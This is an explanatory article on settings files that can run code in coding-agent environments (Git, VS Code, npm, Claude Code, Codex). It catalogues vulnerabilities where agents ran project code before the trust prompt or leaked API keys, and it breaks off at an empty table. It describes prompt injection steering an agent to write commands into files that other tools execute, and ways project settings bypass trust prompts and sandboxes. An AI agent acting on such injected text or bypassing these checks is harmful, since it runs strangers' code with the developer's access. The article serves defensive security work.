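# Configuration files that run code in coding-agent environments: execution, persistence and auditing

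## Why can a settings file run a program?

Executable configuration is a settings file or script that can cause a program to run when a software tool reads it. Programming tools depend on such files in a project folder: editors use them to find out which checker to run on the code, version-control systems to find scripts to run before saving a change, and AI coding agents to find commands to run when a session starts. In its security advice for VS Code (Visual Studio Code, its code editor), Microsoft applies the term to tasks, hooks and the commands that start MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. These commands can start without anyone typing anything, which suits a developer who wrote the file or knows who did. But if a stranger wrote it, the stranger's command runs with the developer's access to files and accounts.

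### The basic terms

A *repository* is a project folder together with its version history, and Git is the program that usually manages it. For example, a weather app's repository might contain the app's source code and a record of every change made to it. *Cloning* a repository means copying it from a server with Git, including the current files and usually the whole history. A developer who wants to correct a label in the app clones the repository, edits the label and offers the change back to the owners. Git keeps its own records, including a settings file and a set of scripts, in a subfolder named `.git`.

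A *coding agent* is a language model that reads and edits a software project and runs commands in it. The model only produces text. The *harness* is the program around it that turns the text into actions and supplies the tools, permissions, settings and logs. Claude Code, for example, is the harness Anthropic makes for its Claude models. When the model requests an edit, Claude Code checks the permissions and writes the file.

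A *hook* is a command that a tool runs automatically at a set event. Git's handbook describes one that runs just before a commit, which saves a change to the history. The sample script that comes with Git checks for stray spaces at the ends of lines, and Git abandons the commit if the script reports a failure.

A *trust prompt* is a question about whether the user trusts a folder's contents, shown when the folder is first opened. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a typical one in Bob, the company's coding assistant. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent folder, or decline and work in a restricted mode. Bob loads no project-specific configuration until the user answers.

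A *sandbox* is a set of enforced limits on what a process can read, write, run or reach over the network. A harness might let a test suite write only inside the project folder, so that a faulty test cannot erase the developer's other files.

*Indirect prompt injection* happens when an agent finds instructions in material it reads and follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a project's README file that contains a line asking AI assistants to praise the project. If the agent adds the praise, it has followed the file's author instead of the user. *Workspace Trust*, VS Code's help page on opening unfamiliar code, notes that an agent may add any file to the model's context, and that any such file "could theoretically result in a prompt injection attack".

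### Why developers want commands to run by themselves

An agent told to do a routine task, such as formatting the code after every edit, will usually do it but may sometimes skip it. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* presents hooks as the remedy, because the harness runs a hook's command every time, whatever the model does.

The guide's formatting example is a fairly harmless case of automatic execution. The developer adds an entry to `.claude/settings.json`, a file in the project folder that Claude Code reads. The entry names an event (a tool has just finished), a filter (only the tools that edit files) and a command. When Claude edits a JavaScript file, the event fires, and Claude Code runs the command and passes it a description of what happened. The command extracts the edited file's path and passes it to Prettier, a program that standardises code layout. Prettier might then change single quotation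 marks to double ones. If the command succeeds, nothing appears in the conversation.

Developers want these commands to run reliably and quietly, but if an intruder put a hostile command in the same place, it would also run every time and be just as easy to miss.

A tool that refused to run anything from a project would be safe but not very useful, because developers rely on automation for more than formatting quotation marks. Editors check code when the developer saves it, and Git hooks can prepare a working folder after a switch to another version. VS Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* notes that a language extension, which adds support for a programming language to an editor, may have to execute code from the project to work at all.

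### When a setting's value is a program

A settings file can run a program because many settings take the name or path of a program as their value, and the tool that reads such a setting then starts that program. Other settings are only data, such as a tab width of four, which affects only how the code looks.

Git's `core.fsmonitor` setting is the clearest example. Git works faster on a large project if another program reports which files have changed, and this setting holds the path of that program. Newer versions of Git have a built-in monitor on Windows and macOS, so Git's manual now also allows true or false there. The same line can therefore either set a preference or name a program for Git to run. A reader has to know what Git does with each possible value of each setting, because the file's format doesn't show the difference.

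In *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, the security researcher justinsteven found that checking which files had changed, committing a change or switching to another version was enough to run the command. Other tools have settings of the same kind. VS Code lets a project specify the path of its linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes, and the editor's PHP extension has a setting for the program that validates PHP code. VS Code does not apply either setting until the user trusts the folder.

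One remedy is for a tool to obey only settings on a safe list and ignore the rest. In 2017 *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a message to the Git developers' mailing list, proposed this. As a precedent, it cited the Linux tool `perf`, whose developers had stopped it from obeying a settings file in whatever folder the user was in. A reply that justinsteven reproduces objected that so many Git settings can run commands that whoever drew up the list would probably miss one, and that switching them off by default would disrupt many people's work. Sonar, which makes code-checking software, later reached much the same view and recommended that tools stop running Git automatically in untrusted folders.

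Developers disagree about who is responsible for the problem. Git's security team regarded these settings as features, and justinsteven agreed, and considered the vulnerable program to be the one that runs Git on an untrusted folder. Some of the software makers he contacted replied that doing so should be safe. Their position is reasonable, since otherwise every program that calls Git has to solve the problem separately. But Git did not change its general behaviour, so editor makers, and later agent makers, had to do the work.

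### Three routes from a file to running code

A file can lead to running code in three ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

On the *direct route*, a tool reads the file and starts the program it names. The formatting hook and `core.fsmonitor` both work this way. The model plays no part in the decision, so training it to be more cautious would not help. The risk depends on when the tool reads the file and whether anyone has approved the contents by then.

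On the *instruction route*, the file contains ordinary prose that no tool executes. The harness adds the text to the model's context, and the model may respond by running a command. For example, a project's instruction file might include a legitimate instruction to run the tests before finishing. A scan for settings that name programs would find nothing in such a file. Whether anything runs depends on the model's response and the harness's permissions for the command.

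On the *write route*, the agent creates or changes a file that another tool later runs. This can happen in ordinary use, since Anthropic's guide suggests that users ask Claude to write hooks. The agent itself only edits a text file. The command runs later, when Claude Code, an editor or Git reads that file, and it may run without the limits that applied to the agent. The delay can be short, because Claude Code normally picks up changes to hook settings while it is running. The guide also includes a sample hook that blocks the agent's edits to sensitive files, including anything in `.git`.

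One incident can involve all three. For example, a line in a README can lead an agent to write a command into a settings file, and the next tool that reads the file runs the command.

### How Git and the editors handled it before agents

Git's main protection is that cloning a repository does not copy its local configuration or hooks, some of which can run arbitrary commands. For this reason, the security note in Git's documentation describes cloning a stranger's repository and looking through its history as generally safe. Git's developers have treated breaches of this protection as bugs. For example, they fixed CVE-2014-9390 (the flaw's number in a public catalogue of security flaws), which let a hostile server overwrite files in a user's `.git` folder on some Windows and Mac systems. One known gap is that an ordinary repository can contain a "bare" repository, which has a different layout,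 and a clone does copy the bare repository's settings. Since version 2.38.0, released in October 2022, users can set Git to ignore such repositories unless they name one explicitly.

This protection doesn't cover projects that arrive by other means, such as a zip archive, which can include the original `.git` folder. It also doesn't cover any other tool's configuration. VS Code, for example, keeps a project's tasks, which are commands for jobs such as building the software, in a folder named `.vscode`. Git treats that folder like any other part of the project, so everyone who clones the repository receives the tasks. They also receive the project's `.claude/settings.json` if it has been committed.

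Microsoft responded by adding Workspace Trust to VS Code 1.57 in 2021. The editor prompts the user to say whether they trust the folder's authors. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the program cannot determine whether code is malicious, but the user may know where it came from. Until the user agrees, the folder stays in Restricted Mode, which allows reading and editing but disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, many extensions and the settings that could start a program. It now disables AI agents as well. New folders now open in this mode with a banner, whereas earlier versions used a dialog box. The editor Zed has a similar mode, and Zed's *Worktree trust* lists project settings, tasks, language servers and MCP servers among the things it blocks.

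A trust prompt of this kind works only if nothing runs before it. In 2021, Sonar and justinsteven independently found that VS Code ran Git several times on opening a folder, before the prompt appeared, because the editor's built-in Git extension declared itself safe for untrusted folders. Git then read `.git/config` and started whatever program `core.fsmonitor` named. The attack needed an archive or other copy that kept its `.git` folder intact, since an ordinary clone would not carry the setting. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2021-43891 and fixed it in December 2021 by keeping the Git extension off until the user trusts the folder. Sonar gives the first fixed version as 1.63.1 in one place and 1.63.2 in another, while justinsteven gives 1.63.1.

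JetBrains code editors, including IntelliJ IDEA, had the same weakness, also triggered by opening a folder. Sonar identifies the flaw as CVE-2022-24346, and later articles repeat that number. However, JetBrains (2022) uses CVE-2022-24346 in its security bulletin for a problem with right-to-left text characters, and lists code that runs "without the user's permission on opening a project" as CVE-2022-24345. The bulletin is very probably right, because its entry for CVE-2022-24345 includes the internal tracking number that JetBrains had given justinsteven for his report. The sources also disagree about which version fixed the flaw. JetBrains gives 2021.2.4, while Sonar and justinsteven both give 2021.3.1, which made Git wait until the user trusts the project. Version 2021.3.1 and later have the fix by either account.

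### What coding agents add

Agents start tools that the user didn't ask for, as editors did in 2021, and the same flaw has returned. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Claude Code ran Git before the user had answered the trust prompt, a fault that Anthropic had patched by version 2.0.71. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported the same pattern in seven command-line agents. They ran Git in the background to learn which version of the project they were in and which files had changed, and commands named in the project's settings then ran outside the agents' sandboxes. Unlike editors, agents also run commands that the model chooses as it works, and each of those may read configuration files too.

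The other two additions are bigger changes. An editor only displays a comment in a source file, whereas an agent may follow instructions in it. An editor also mostly saves what a person has typed, while an agent writes files that the developer may never open, including files that other tools will run. Both can happen long after the user has answered the trust prompt. The user decides when opening a folder whether to trust the people who wrote its files, but an agent in a trusted folder can later fetch a web page written by someone else.

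## Which files can start code, and when?

The files that can start code fall into five groups: Git settings, editor settings, package and build files, shell and runtime settings, and the files that configure coding agents. Cloning a repository copies most editor and agent files, but the tools that read them usually wait until the user trusts the folder. Git runs its hooks and filters without a prompt, but cloning doesn't copy them. Cloning does copy a project's build and test scripts, and they run without a trust check when someone types the usual build or test command.

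### Git

By default, Git looks for hooks in `.git/hooks`, where each script is named after its event. According to Git's hooks manual, the `core.hooksPath` setting can point Git to a different folder, and Git ignores any script without execute permission. A team can't share hooks by committing them, because Git doesn't track its own hooks folder, as dsebastien notes in *Git 2.54*. Hook managers such as Husky get around this. Husky normally sets up the hooks when a developer installs the project's packages.

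Since version 2.54, released in April 2026, Git also accepts hooks in its configuration files. Each entry pairs an event with a command, which can be a program's path or a line of shell code. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) gives the example of a linter and a scanner for leaked passwords that run before each commit. An entry in the user's personal settings applies to every repository on the machine. Git runs the configured hooks in the order it reads them, then runs the script in the hooks folder.

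Anyone who checks only `.git/hooks` will now miss some hooks. `git hook list` prints the hooks for a given event, and Git's manual describes an option that also shows whether each configured hook comes from the repository, user or system settings. A configured hook stays active until someone removes or disables it.

A *filter* changes a file's contents as they enter or leave Git's storage. Its "clean" command runs when a developer adds a file, and its "smudge" command runs when Git copies a file into the working folder, for example when the developer switches to another version. Git's attributes manual describes a filter that tidies the indentation of C programs, and others that decrypt files or download content stored elsewhere. Git normally starts the command once for each file, but a filter can also be a single process that handles all the files and exits when the Git command finishes.

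A repository's `.gitattributes` file assigns a filter's name to certain files, and the user's Git configuration gives the commands for that name. Cloning a repository copies its `.gitattributes` file but not the configuration. If the user's configuration has no commands for the name, Git by default leaves the files' contents unchanged. So a stranger's `.gitattributes` file can't introduce a new command, but it can make Git run a filter the user has already configured.

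Diff drivers let Git show differences in files that aren't plain text, for instance by running a program that extracts the words from a PDF. They also need both an entry in `.gitattributes`, which can be cloned with the repository, and a command in the Git configuration, which cloning doesn't copy. The file-monitor setting, `core.fsmonitor`, is set only in the Git configuration.

### Editors

A developer can start a VS Code task by hand or set it to run whenever the folder opens. *Make VS Code Automatically Run Your Project Startup Commands*, from master.dev, uses the automatic option to start a development server and notes that a permission prompt may appear the first time. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, advises caution with unexpected `.vscode` folders because opening a project can start a task this way.

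Turning automatic tasks off by default could give users time to notice that they had trusted a malicious folder, because a task that runs on opening gives them none. They would still be vulnerable after trusting the folder, since the editor and its extensions run project code for autocomplete, compilation and tests, as a VS Code team member argued in a quote in Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026).

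Some settings hold the path of a linter or the project's Python interpreter. That program starts when an extension needs it, which may be as soon as the user opens a source file. Debug configurations also name programs, but those start only when the user begins a debugging session.

A *development container* is an isolated environment that gives everyone on a team the same tools. Its configuration is kept in the project's `.devcontainer` folder and can include commands that run at several stages. `initializeCommand` runs on the developer's machine, so the container doesn't confine it. `postCreateCommand` runs inside the container after it is created, and `postStartCommand` runs inside it at every start. VS Code automatically trusts some of these setups, including a running container that the user attaches to, on the grounds that the user should already trust that container.

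In both VS Code and Zed, the decision to trust a folder lasts across restarts. VS Code keeps a list of trusted folders and extends the trust to their subfolders. Zed saves the choice separately for each folder and remote connection.

### Packages and builds

A package manager downloads the ready-made code a project uses, called its dependencies. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, reads a `package.json` file, where a project or dependency can list lifecycle scripts. Some dependencies need these scripts because part of their code must be compiled on the machine where it will run. According to the *scripts* page of npm's manual, such compilation is the only valid use of the `preinstall` and `install` scripts.

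The same page lists the scripts that each command runs. When a developer types `npm install` in a project, npm runs the project's own `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall` and `prepare` scripts, among others. Projects usually compile their source code in `prepare`. For `npm test`, npm runs `pretest`, `test` and `posttest`. The `pre` and `post` prefixes work for any script, so `npm run build` runs a script named `prebuild` before `build`.

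Sometimes a file's presence is enough to start code. If a package contains a `binding.gyp` file and no `install` or `preinstall` script, npm compiles the package by default. If a project has a `server.js` file and no `start` script, `npm start` runs that file.

npm changed its defaults for dependencies in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 no longer runs a dependency's install scripts, or compiles a package because of a `binding.gyp` file, without the project's approval. It also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or a web address unless the user allows them. In a blog post on the change, Robert describes it as the first break in sixteen years of running such scripts automatically, and notes that the project's own scripts still run.

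npm 12 skips an unapproved script, completes the installation and lists what it skipped. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, warns that a package which needed compiling then fails later, when the program tries to load it. The image library sharp is one example. A stricter setting makes the installation itself fail, which is pnpm's default.

Developers approve scripts with `npm approve-scripts`. According to npm's manual, an approval normally covers only the version the developer reviewed, and an earlier refusal overrides a later attempt to approve the same package. When incomplete records prevent npm from verifying a package's version, it approves the package by name alone. npm can't save project approvals for programs that the user installs for the whole machine or runs once with `npx`, so the user has to allow their scripts on the command line or in personal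 settings.

The approvals are stored in `package.json`, and GitHub recommends committing them, so anyone who clones the project gets them too. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts*, a guide from a maker of website software, mentions that the company's starter projects come with the list already filled in. The new default therefore does much more to protect a project from its dependencies than to protect a developer from the project's author, who wrote both the list and the scripts that need no approval.

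The default also depends on the installed version. npm 11 can keep the same list, but the list is only advisory, according to npm's manual for that version, and the scripts still run. Gooding reported in July that the npm team hoped to bring npm 12 to versions 24 and 26 of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, though the decision was up to Node's developers.

pnpm, an alternative to npm, has blocked dependencies' install scripts by default since version 10. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.26*, announced that it would also block the `prepare` scripts of dependencies from Git repositories. In the current version 12, an installation ends with an error if it comes across a script that nobody has approved or refused. pnpm's *Build Settings* lists two behaviours that could surprise a careful user. The option to ignore all scripts doesn't stop `.pnpmfile.mjs`, a JavaScript file with which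 a project can customise pnpm. And `pnpm run` first installs the project's packages if they are out of date, so a request to run one script can set off several others.

Other languages have similar files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists Composer (PHP) and Bundler (Ruby) among the tools whose configuration can contain a command. Test configuration needs the same attention because it is often a program. For example, the JavaScript test runner Jest accepts a configuration file written in JavaScript and executes it to get the settings.

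These tools normally run the project's own scripts without first showing a trust prompt. The scripts run each time the project is installed, built or tested, and stop when that step finishes unless they leave a process running. They can also have a lasting effect by changing another file.

### Shells and runtimes

A shell is the program that interprets typed commands, and its startup files hold a user's shortcuts and preferences. Bash, for example, runs the commands in `.bashrc`, a file in the user's home folder, whenever it opens an interactive session. Cloning a repository doesn't install this file, but an intruder who can write to the home folder can add commands to it. Bash then runs those commands in every new interactive session, without asking the user, until someone removes them.

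Some shells also run code because of the folder they are in. They may load a `.env` file or have startup scripts that refer to the current folder. VS Code therefore blocks its terminal until the user trusts the project.

An *environment variable* is a named value that a program receives when it starts and usually passes to the programs it starts. `PATH` lists the folders to search when a command gives only a program's name. `BASH_ENV` can name a file that Bash runs before a script, `NODE_OPTIONS` changes how Node starts, and `PYTHONPATH` adds folders where Python looks for code. Developers use such variables to choose between versions of a tool or load a debugging aid.

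Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that these variables take effect at different times. `BASH_ENV` takes effect only when a suitable Bash process starts, and `PYTHONPATH` only when Python starts. A variable disappears with the processes that hold it, but a project file can set it again for later ones. Claude Code's project settings can define variables for a session and the programs it starts, and pnpm has a setting that supplies `NODE_OPTIONS` to lifecycle scripts.

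### Agent harnesses

Agent hooks serve the same purpose as Git hooks, but they run on events in the agent's work, such as the start of a session or a request to use a tool. GitHub (2026) recommends them in VS Code for enforcing policies, running linters and blocking commands. VS Code also reads the hooks in Claude Code's `.claude/settings.json`. Agent hooks run only if the user trusts the folder, and OpenAI's agent Codex also requires a review of each new or changed hook, except those an administrator manages.

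An MCP server might let an agent search a company's documentation or query a database. A remote server runs on another machine, so connecting to it starts nothing locally. A local server is a program on the developer's computer, and the project's configuration specifies which program to start and with what options. VS Code warns that servers in a project's configuration can start without a further prompt once the user trusts the folder. Datadog found that Codex started these servers as soon as a trusted project opened, before the user had typed anything or the model had requested a tool. The separate review of hooks didn't cover these servers.

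A *skill* is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, and it may include scripts. The model reads the instructions when they seem relevant and may then run the scripts. Datadog's earlier work described skills containing commands that the harness ran before the model saw the text. Skills can also arrive with a dependency. Since version 12.11, pnpm can link them from a package into folders such as `.claude/skills`, but only after the user approves. Dart's *Skills* describes a similar tool for that programming language. Plugins and editor extensions, which a user normally installs separately, can also include skills and other code.

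Permission rules don't start programs, but they determine whether the user sees a prompt before the agent starts one. Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) release notes list commands that run without confirmation when terminal auto-approval is on, including the npm, yarn and pnpm subcommands that Microsoft considers safe. Such rules approve commands by name, but what some commands do depends on the project's files. If a user permits `npm test`, the agent can run whatever test script `package.json` currently defines.

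Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` work only by the instruction route, so the same permission rules apply to any command that results.

### The catalogue

The table assumes current versions and default settings. "Trust" means that the tool waits until the user trusts the folder.

| File or setting | What reads it | What triggers it | Travels with a clone? | Prompt first? | How long it lasts |
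|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Git** | | | | | |
| Hooks in `.git/hooks` or Git configuration | Git | A set event, such as a commit | No | No | Until someone removes or disables it |
| Clean and smudge filters | Git | Adding or checking out a matching file | The filter's name does; its commands don't | No | Until someone removes the definition |
| Diff drivers | Git | Showing changes to a matching file | The driver's name does; its command doesn't | No | Until someone removes the definition |
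| `core.fsmonitor` | Git | Checking which files have changed | No | No | Until someone changes the setting |
| **Editors** | | | | | |
| Tasks in `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code, Zed | A user's request; in VS Code, also opening the folder | Yes | Trust, and possibly a first-run prompt in VS Code | While the file and the trust remain |
| Program paths in `.vscode/settings.json` | VS Code and its extensions | An extension needing the program | Yes | Trust | While the file and the trust remain |
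| Commands in `.devcontainer` | Editors that support development containers | Creating or starting the container | Yes | Depends on how the user opens it | Once per container or at every start |
| **Packages and builds** | | | | | |
| A dependency's install scripts | npm, pnpm | Installation | No, they come with the download | Needs approval, which may travel with the project | Can run at later installations |
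| The project's own install scripts | npm, pnpm | Installation | Yes | No | Can run at later installations |
| Build and test scripts and configuration | Package managers, test runners | A build or test | Yes | No | Every build or test |
| **Shells and runtimes** | | | | | |
| Startup files such as `.bashrc` | The shell | Opening a session | No | No | Until someone edits the file |
| Environment variables | Shells, runtimes and other programs | A matching program starting | Only if a project file sets them | Depends on that file | Until the process ends, unless a file sets them again |
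| **Agent harnesses** | | | | | |
| Hooks in `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code, VS Code | Session start, tool use and other events | Yes | Trust | While the entry and the trust remain |
| Local MCP servers in `.vscode/mcp.json` or `.codex/config.toml` | VS Code, Codex | In Codex, opening the project; in VS Code, any time after trust | Yes | Trust | Can start again in later sessions |
| Skills | The harness and the model | A relevant task or a user's request | Yes, or with a package | Trust; pnpm also needs approval | Until someone removes it |
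| Plugins and extensions | The harness or editor | Varies | Usually no | The user installs them | Until someone removes them |
| Permission rules | The harness | The model requesting an action | If they are in a project file | They decide whether one appears | Until someone removes the rule |
| Instruction files | The model, through the harness | The harness adding them to the context | Yes | Permission rules apply to any command that follows | Until someone edits the file |

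### One project from opening to commit

Suppose Ana joins the team that develops the weather app and clones its repository. She uses npm 12, Git 2.54 and VS Code with its built-in agent. Everything in the project is harmless.

When a developer opens the folder and trusts it, an automatic task starts a small server that previews the app's pages (1). When she opens the README, an extension starts the spelling checker at the path in the project's settings (2).

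She then starts an agent session. A hook prints the team's list of unfinished work for the model to read (3), and the project's MCP server starts so that the agent can look up weather stations (4).

Next she types `npm install`. This runs an image library's install script, which the team has approved in `package.json`, and the script compiles some code (5). npm skips a mapping library's install script because nobody has approved it, so that script doesn't count. The project's `prepare` script then runs (6). It compiles the app and adds two entries to Ana's local Git configuration: a hook that runs a linter before each commit, and a filter that removes a developer's home town from a sample settings file.

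She types `npm test`. The `pretest` script generates a week of fake weather data (7), the `test` script starts the test runner (8), and the runner's configuration starts a mock forecasting service for the app to contact (9).

Finally, she adds the settings file to Git, which runs the new filter (10), and commits it, which runs the linter (11).

Configuration has started a program at eleven points. Ana clearly wanted some of these programs to run, since people who type `npm test` expect tests to run. But she answered only one question about trust, and perhaps a second about the automatic task, both before the agent session began.

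The clone included `package.json` but not the last two programs. A script in `package.json` then created the Git settings that cloning leaves out. Hook managers work similarly. Git's protection therefore works when someone only clones and reads a project, but an installation can undo it.

If the agent ran the commands for installing, testing and committing, the same seven programs would start. An approval prompt for `npm test` would normally show only that command, not the three programs it starts.

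### Why a list of filenames is never complete

A security team might search every project for the files in the table. Datadog published a search of this kind, which checks editor, container and agent files for about twenty keywords. Datadog advises treating matches as leads to investigate and not treating an empty result as proof of safety.

These files often refer to others. A hook's entry may be a single line that names a script, and the script can change while the line stays the same. Codex has recorded the exact definition of each hook since version 0.129.0, so a changed definition needs a new review, but the record doesn't include the script's contents. Similarly, Gooding notes that npm's review command shows the command each package would run, but not which files the script reads or whether it contacts the network. SafeDep found that the Miasma worm's launcher files each contained only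 a short command that started a script stored elsewhere.

The names and locations of files that can start code also change. VS Code's `chat.agentFilesLocations` setting lets users add folders where the editor looks for agent definitions, and GitHub (2026) announced a preview feature that allows hooks in the header of those definition files. Someone searching for hook files could easily mistake such a file for a plain description of an agent. A tool can also start reading files written for another tool. VS Code began reading Claude's instructions, agents, skills and hooks in version 1.109, so a team that has never installed Claude Code can't assume that a `.claude` folder does nothing.

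The deeper problem, as with `core.fsmonitor`, is that any program can treat a setting as the name of something to run. For example, a dependency downloaded from a Git repository could include an `.npmrc` file, whose npm settings can include the location of the Git program. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explained that this could run code during installation even when the user had told npm to ignore all scripts. npm 11.10 added an option to refuse Git dependencies, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) described the new default of refusing them as closing that path. Datadog's search, which came out after the fix, doesn't cover `.npmrc`.

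Editor extensions add more ways for a project's settings to start code, because each extension can interpret those settings in its own way. VS Code's guide for extension makers gives the example of an extension that passes a setting's value as an option to another program, and notes that its list of cases isn't exhaustive. Environment variables can also start code, and Datadog concludes that a list of forbidden names "will always be incomplete" because any program can treat a variable as an instruction to run something.

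A tool's developers are better placed to decide which settings a project's files may control, because they know what each setting does. pnpm's developers have done this for the feature that shares compiled packages between machines. A project's file may specify which packages to share, but pnpm accepts the server's address and the signing keys only from the user's own configuration or environment, and reports an error if the project's file sets them. The manual explains that "a cloned repository is not a trust root".

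## Can project code run before the developer agrees to anything?

Researchers have repeatedly found coding agents that ran a project's code before the developer agreed to the trust prompt, which is meant to prevent this. In most of these cases, the harness applied a setting from the project, or ran Git in the project's folder, while it was still starting up. Agent makers have fixed most of the published flaws, although one later returned. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by contrast comes with the trust prompt turned off.

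### From launch to the first request

A command-line agent does a good deal of work before the developer can type anything. A typical sequence is:

1. The harness reads its settings, including any in the project folder.
2. It runs Git in the background to find out the current branch and which files have changed, so that it can pass this on to the model.
3. It shows the trust prompt.
4. It starts helpers, such as the project's MCP servers and any hooks for the start of a session.
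5. It accepts the developer's first request.

The order varies between agents and versions. In current versions of Claude Code, for example, some Git queries run after the prompt, but Datadog Security Labs found that they still run before the first request.

Permission prompts and the sandbox don't help much during startup because they apply to commands the model requests, and the model hasn't requested any yet. The harness starts these programs itself, with the developer's full access to files and accounts. If the project can influence either of the first two steps, its author may be able to run code on the developer's machine before the developer has answered any question.

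Even if a harness shows the trust prompt first, it needs some settings just to start, such as which account to use, and it has to check whether the user has already trusted the folder. The safe approach is to read this information only from places that the project's author can't control. Codex moved in that direction with version 0.122.0, which, according to Datadog, stopped loading hooks and execution policies from untrusted projects.

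### Settings that Claude Code obeyed too early

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. All three involved `.claude/settings.json`, the project settings file, which comes with a cloned repository. Two took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the third, hooks ran without further warning after the user had agreed to trust the folder.

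The more serious of these is CVE-2025-59536. A project can list MCP servers in a file named `.mcp.json`, and Claude Code is supposed to ask the user before starting them. But the project's settings file could approve the servers in advance, so that a team didn't have to approve them on every machine. Claude Code read this approval at startup and started the servers immediately. The researchers tested this with a server command that opened the calculator, which appeared on top of the unanswered trust prompt. A stranger's project could have run any other command in the same way.

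Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by making the servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings. MITRE's public catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-59536*, lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version.

In CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code leaked the user's API key without running a program. A project's settings could change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code applied the new address and sent several requests before the user could answer the prompt asking whether to open the folder. Every request included the API key, which identifies the account and lets its holder run up charges on it, so a hostile project could send the key to its author's server. Even in a harmless project, Claude Code sent Anthropic file names and the text of recent commit messages in these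 early requests.

GitHub rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium severity, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*, a page in the US government's vulnerability database. But Donenfeld and Vanunu thought it could do more damage than code running on one machine, because a stolen key could expose files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. Their concern seems justified for teams that share files this way, though a developer working alone would mainly risk charges run up with the stolen key.

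Anthropic's fix was to send no requests until the user answers the prompt. NVD lists 2.0.65 as the first fixed version. Check Point dates the fix to 28 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with NVD's version number because Nizry indicates that a later version, 2.0.71, was out by 16 December.

Nizry, a researcher at Sonar, found two more settings whose commands Claude Code ran before the prompt. One names a script that supplies the user's API key, and the other is a hook. Version 2.0.71 fixed this too.

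In two later cases, the trust prompt did not appear at all. The first is CVE-2026-33068. Claude Code has a permission mode, which determines how often it asks before acting, and it set this mode before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code read the mode from several settings files, including the project's. A project could therefore choose the mode that skips permission checks, and Claude Code would then skip the trust prompt as well. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* lists the fix in version 2.1.53.

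CVE-2026-40068 involved worktrees, which are extra working folders that share one repository's history. A file named `commondir` tells Git where the shared records are. Claude Code also used this file to decide whether the user had already trusted a folder, but didn't check that its contents were genuine. A hostile repository could use the file to name a folder the user trusted and be treated as part of it. Claude Code would then skip the trust prompt and immediately run the hooks in the project's settings. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder, which makes this flaw harder to exploit than the others. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected and 2.1.84 as fixed.

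To be exposed to any of these flaws, a developer only had to clone a malicious project and start Claude Code in it.

### How the Git flaw came back

Claude Code's Git queries had already caused a security flaw at startup before Sonar examined them. Vulners' *CVE-2025-59041* describes how Claude Code inserted the user's email address from the Git settings into a command that it ran at startup, so a malicious address could run code before the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.105.

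Nizry then logged the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the prompt. One of the commands was `git status`, which triggers the `core.fsmonitor` setting, as in the VS Code flaw of 2021. Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the prompt in version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025.

The fix was too narrow, as Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, to look up details such as the project's remote address and recently changed files. One of these commands could be made to check commit signatures using a program named in the project's Git configuration, though several other settings that seemed likely to start a program did not work. Version 2.0.71 fixed the signature-checking flaw. According to Nizry, Anthropic's patches now delayed risky steps until the user had agreed.

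The original flaw returned about six months later. Manifold Security found that version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, again applied the file-monitor setting at startup. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), a developer's account, Manifold told Anthropic on 26 June, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of another received the same day. Version 2.1.196 fixed the flaw.

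paddo's explanation for the problem's return is that Claude Code, unlike VS Code, doesn't wait for trust before it uses Git, but removes dangerous settings each time it calls Git. Anthropic's developers then have to remember to do this in every new feature that uses Git, and for every setting that can start a program. There is some support for this description of the current design from grith, a company that sells a security layer for coding agents, which found that Claude Code blanks the file-monitor setting on every Git call and that this stops the attack. But grith ran its test after the June fix, so the result can't show what went wrong before it. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had kept Nizry's safer order for some commands and then added a new command that ran before the prompt.

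Users had little chance of noticing any of this. paddo read the published change notes for version 2.0.34 and for every version from 2.1.196 on, and found no mention of Git, the file monitor or the trust prompt. paddo also tested version 2.1.259 with a harmless script in an untrusted folder. Git ran the script when paddo ran Git directly, but Claude Code did not trigger it. The test covered only the mode in which Claude Code answers a single request and exits.

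Programs other than Git can also cause this problem. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* records that Claude Code could be tricked into running a project's plugins for Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, before the prompt. This affected people with Yarn 3.0 or later, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 1.0.39.

### GitSpawn: eight flaws in seven agents

On 1 September 2026, Manifold published its Claude Code findings and similar ones in six other agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News reported that four of the eight flaws were still unpatched at publication, and that Manifold had seen the same pattern in other agents it did not name. According to paddo, five of Manifold's reports were duplicates, so other researchers were finding these flaws independently, and attackers presumably could have too.

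The table gives the latest published status of each flaw. For those without a known fix, it gives only the status.

| Agent | Status |
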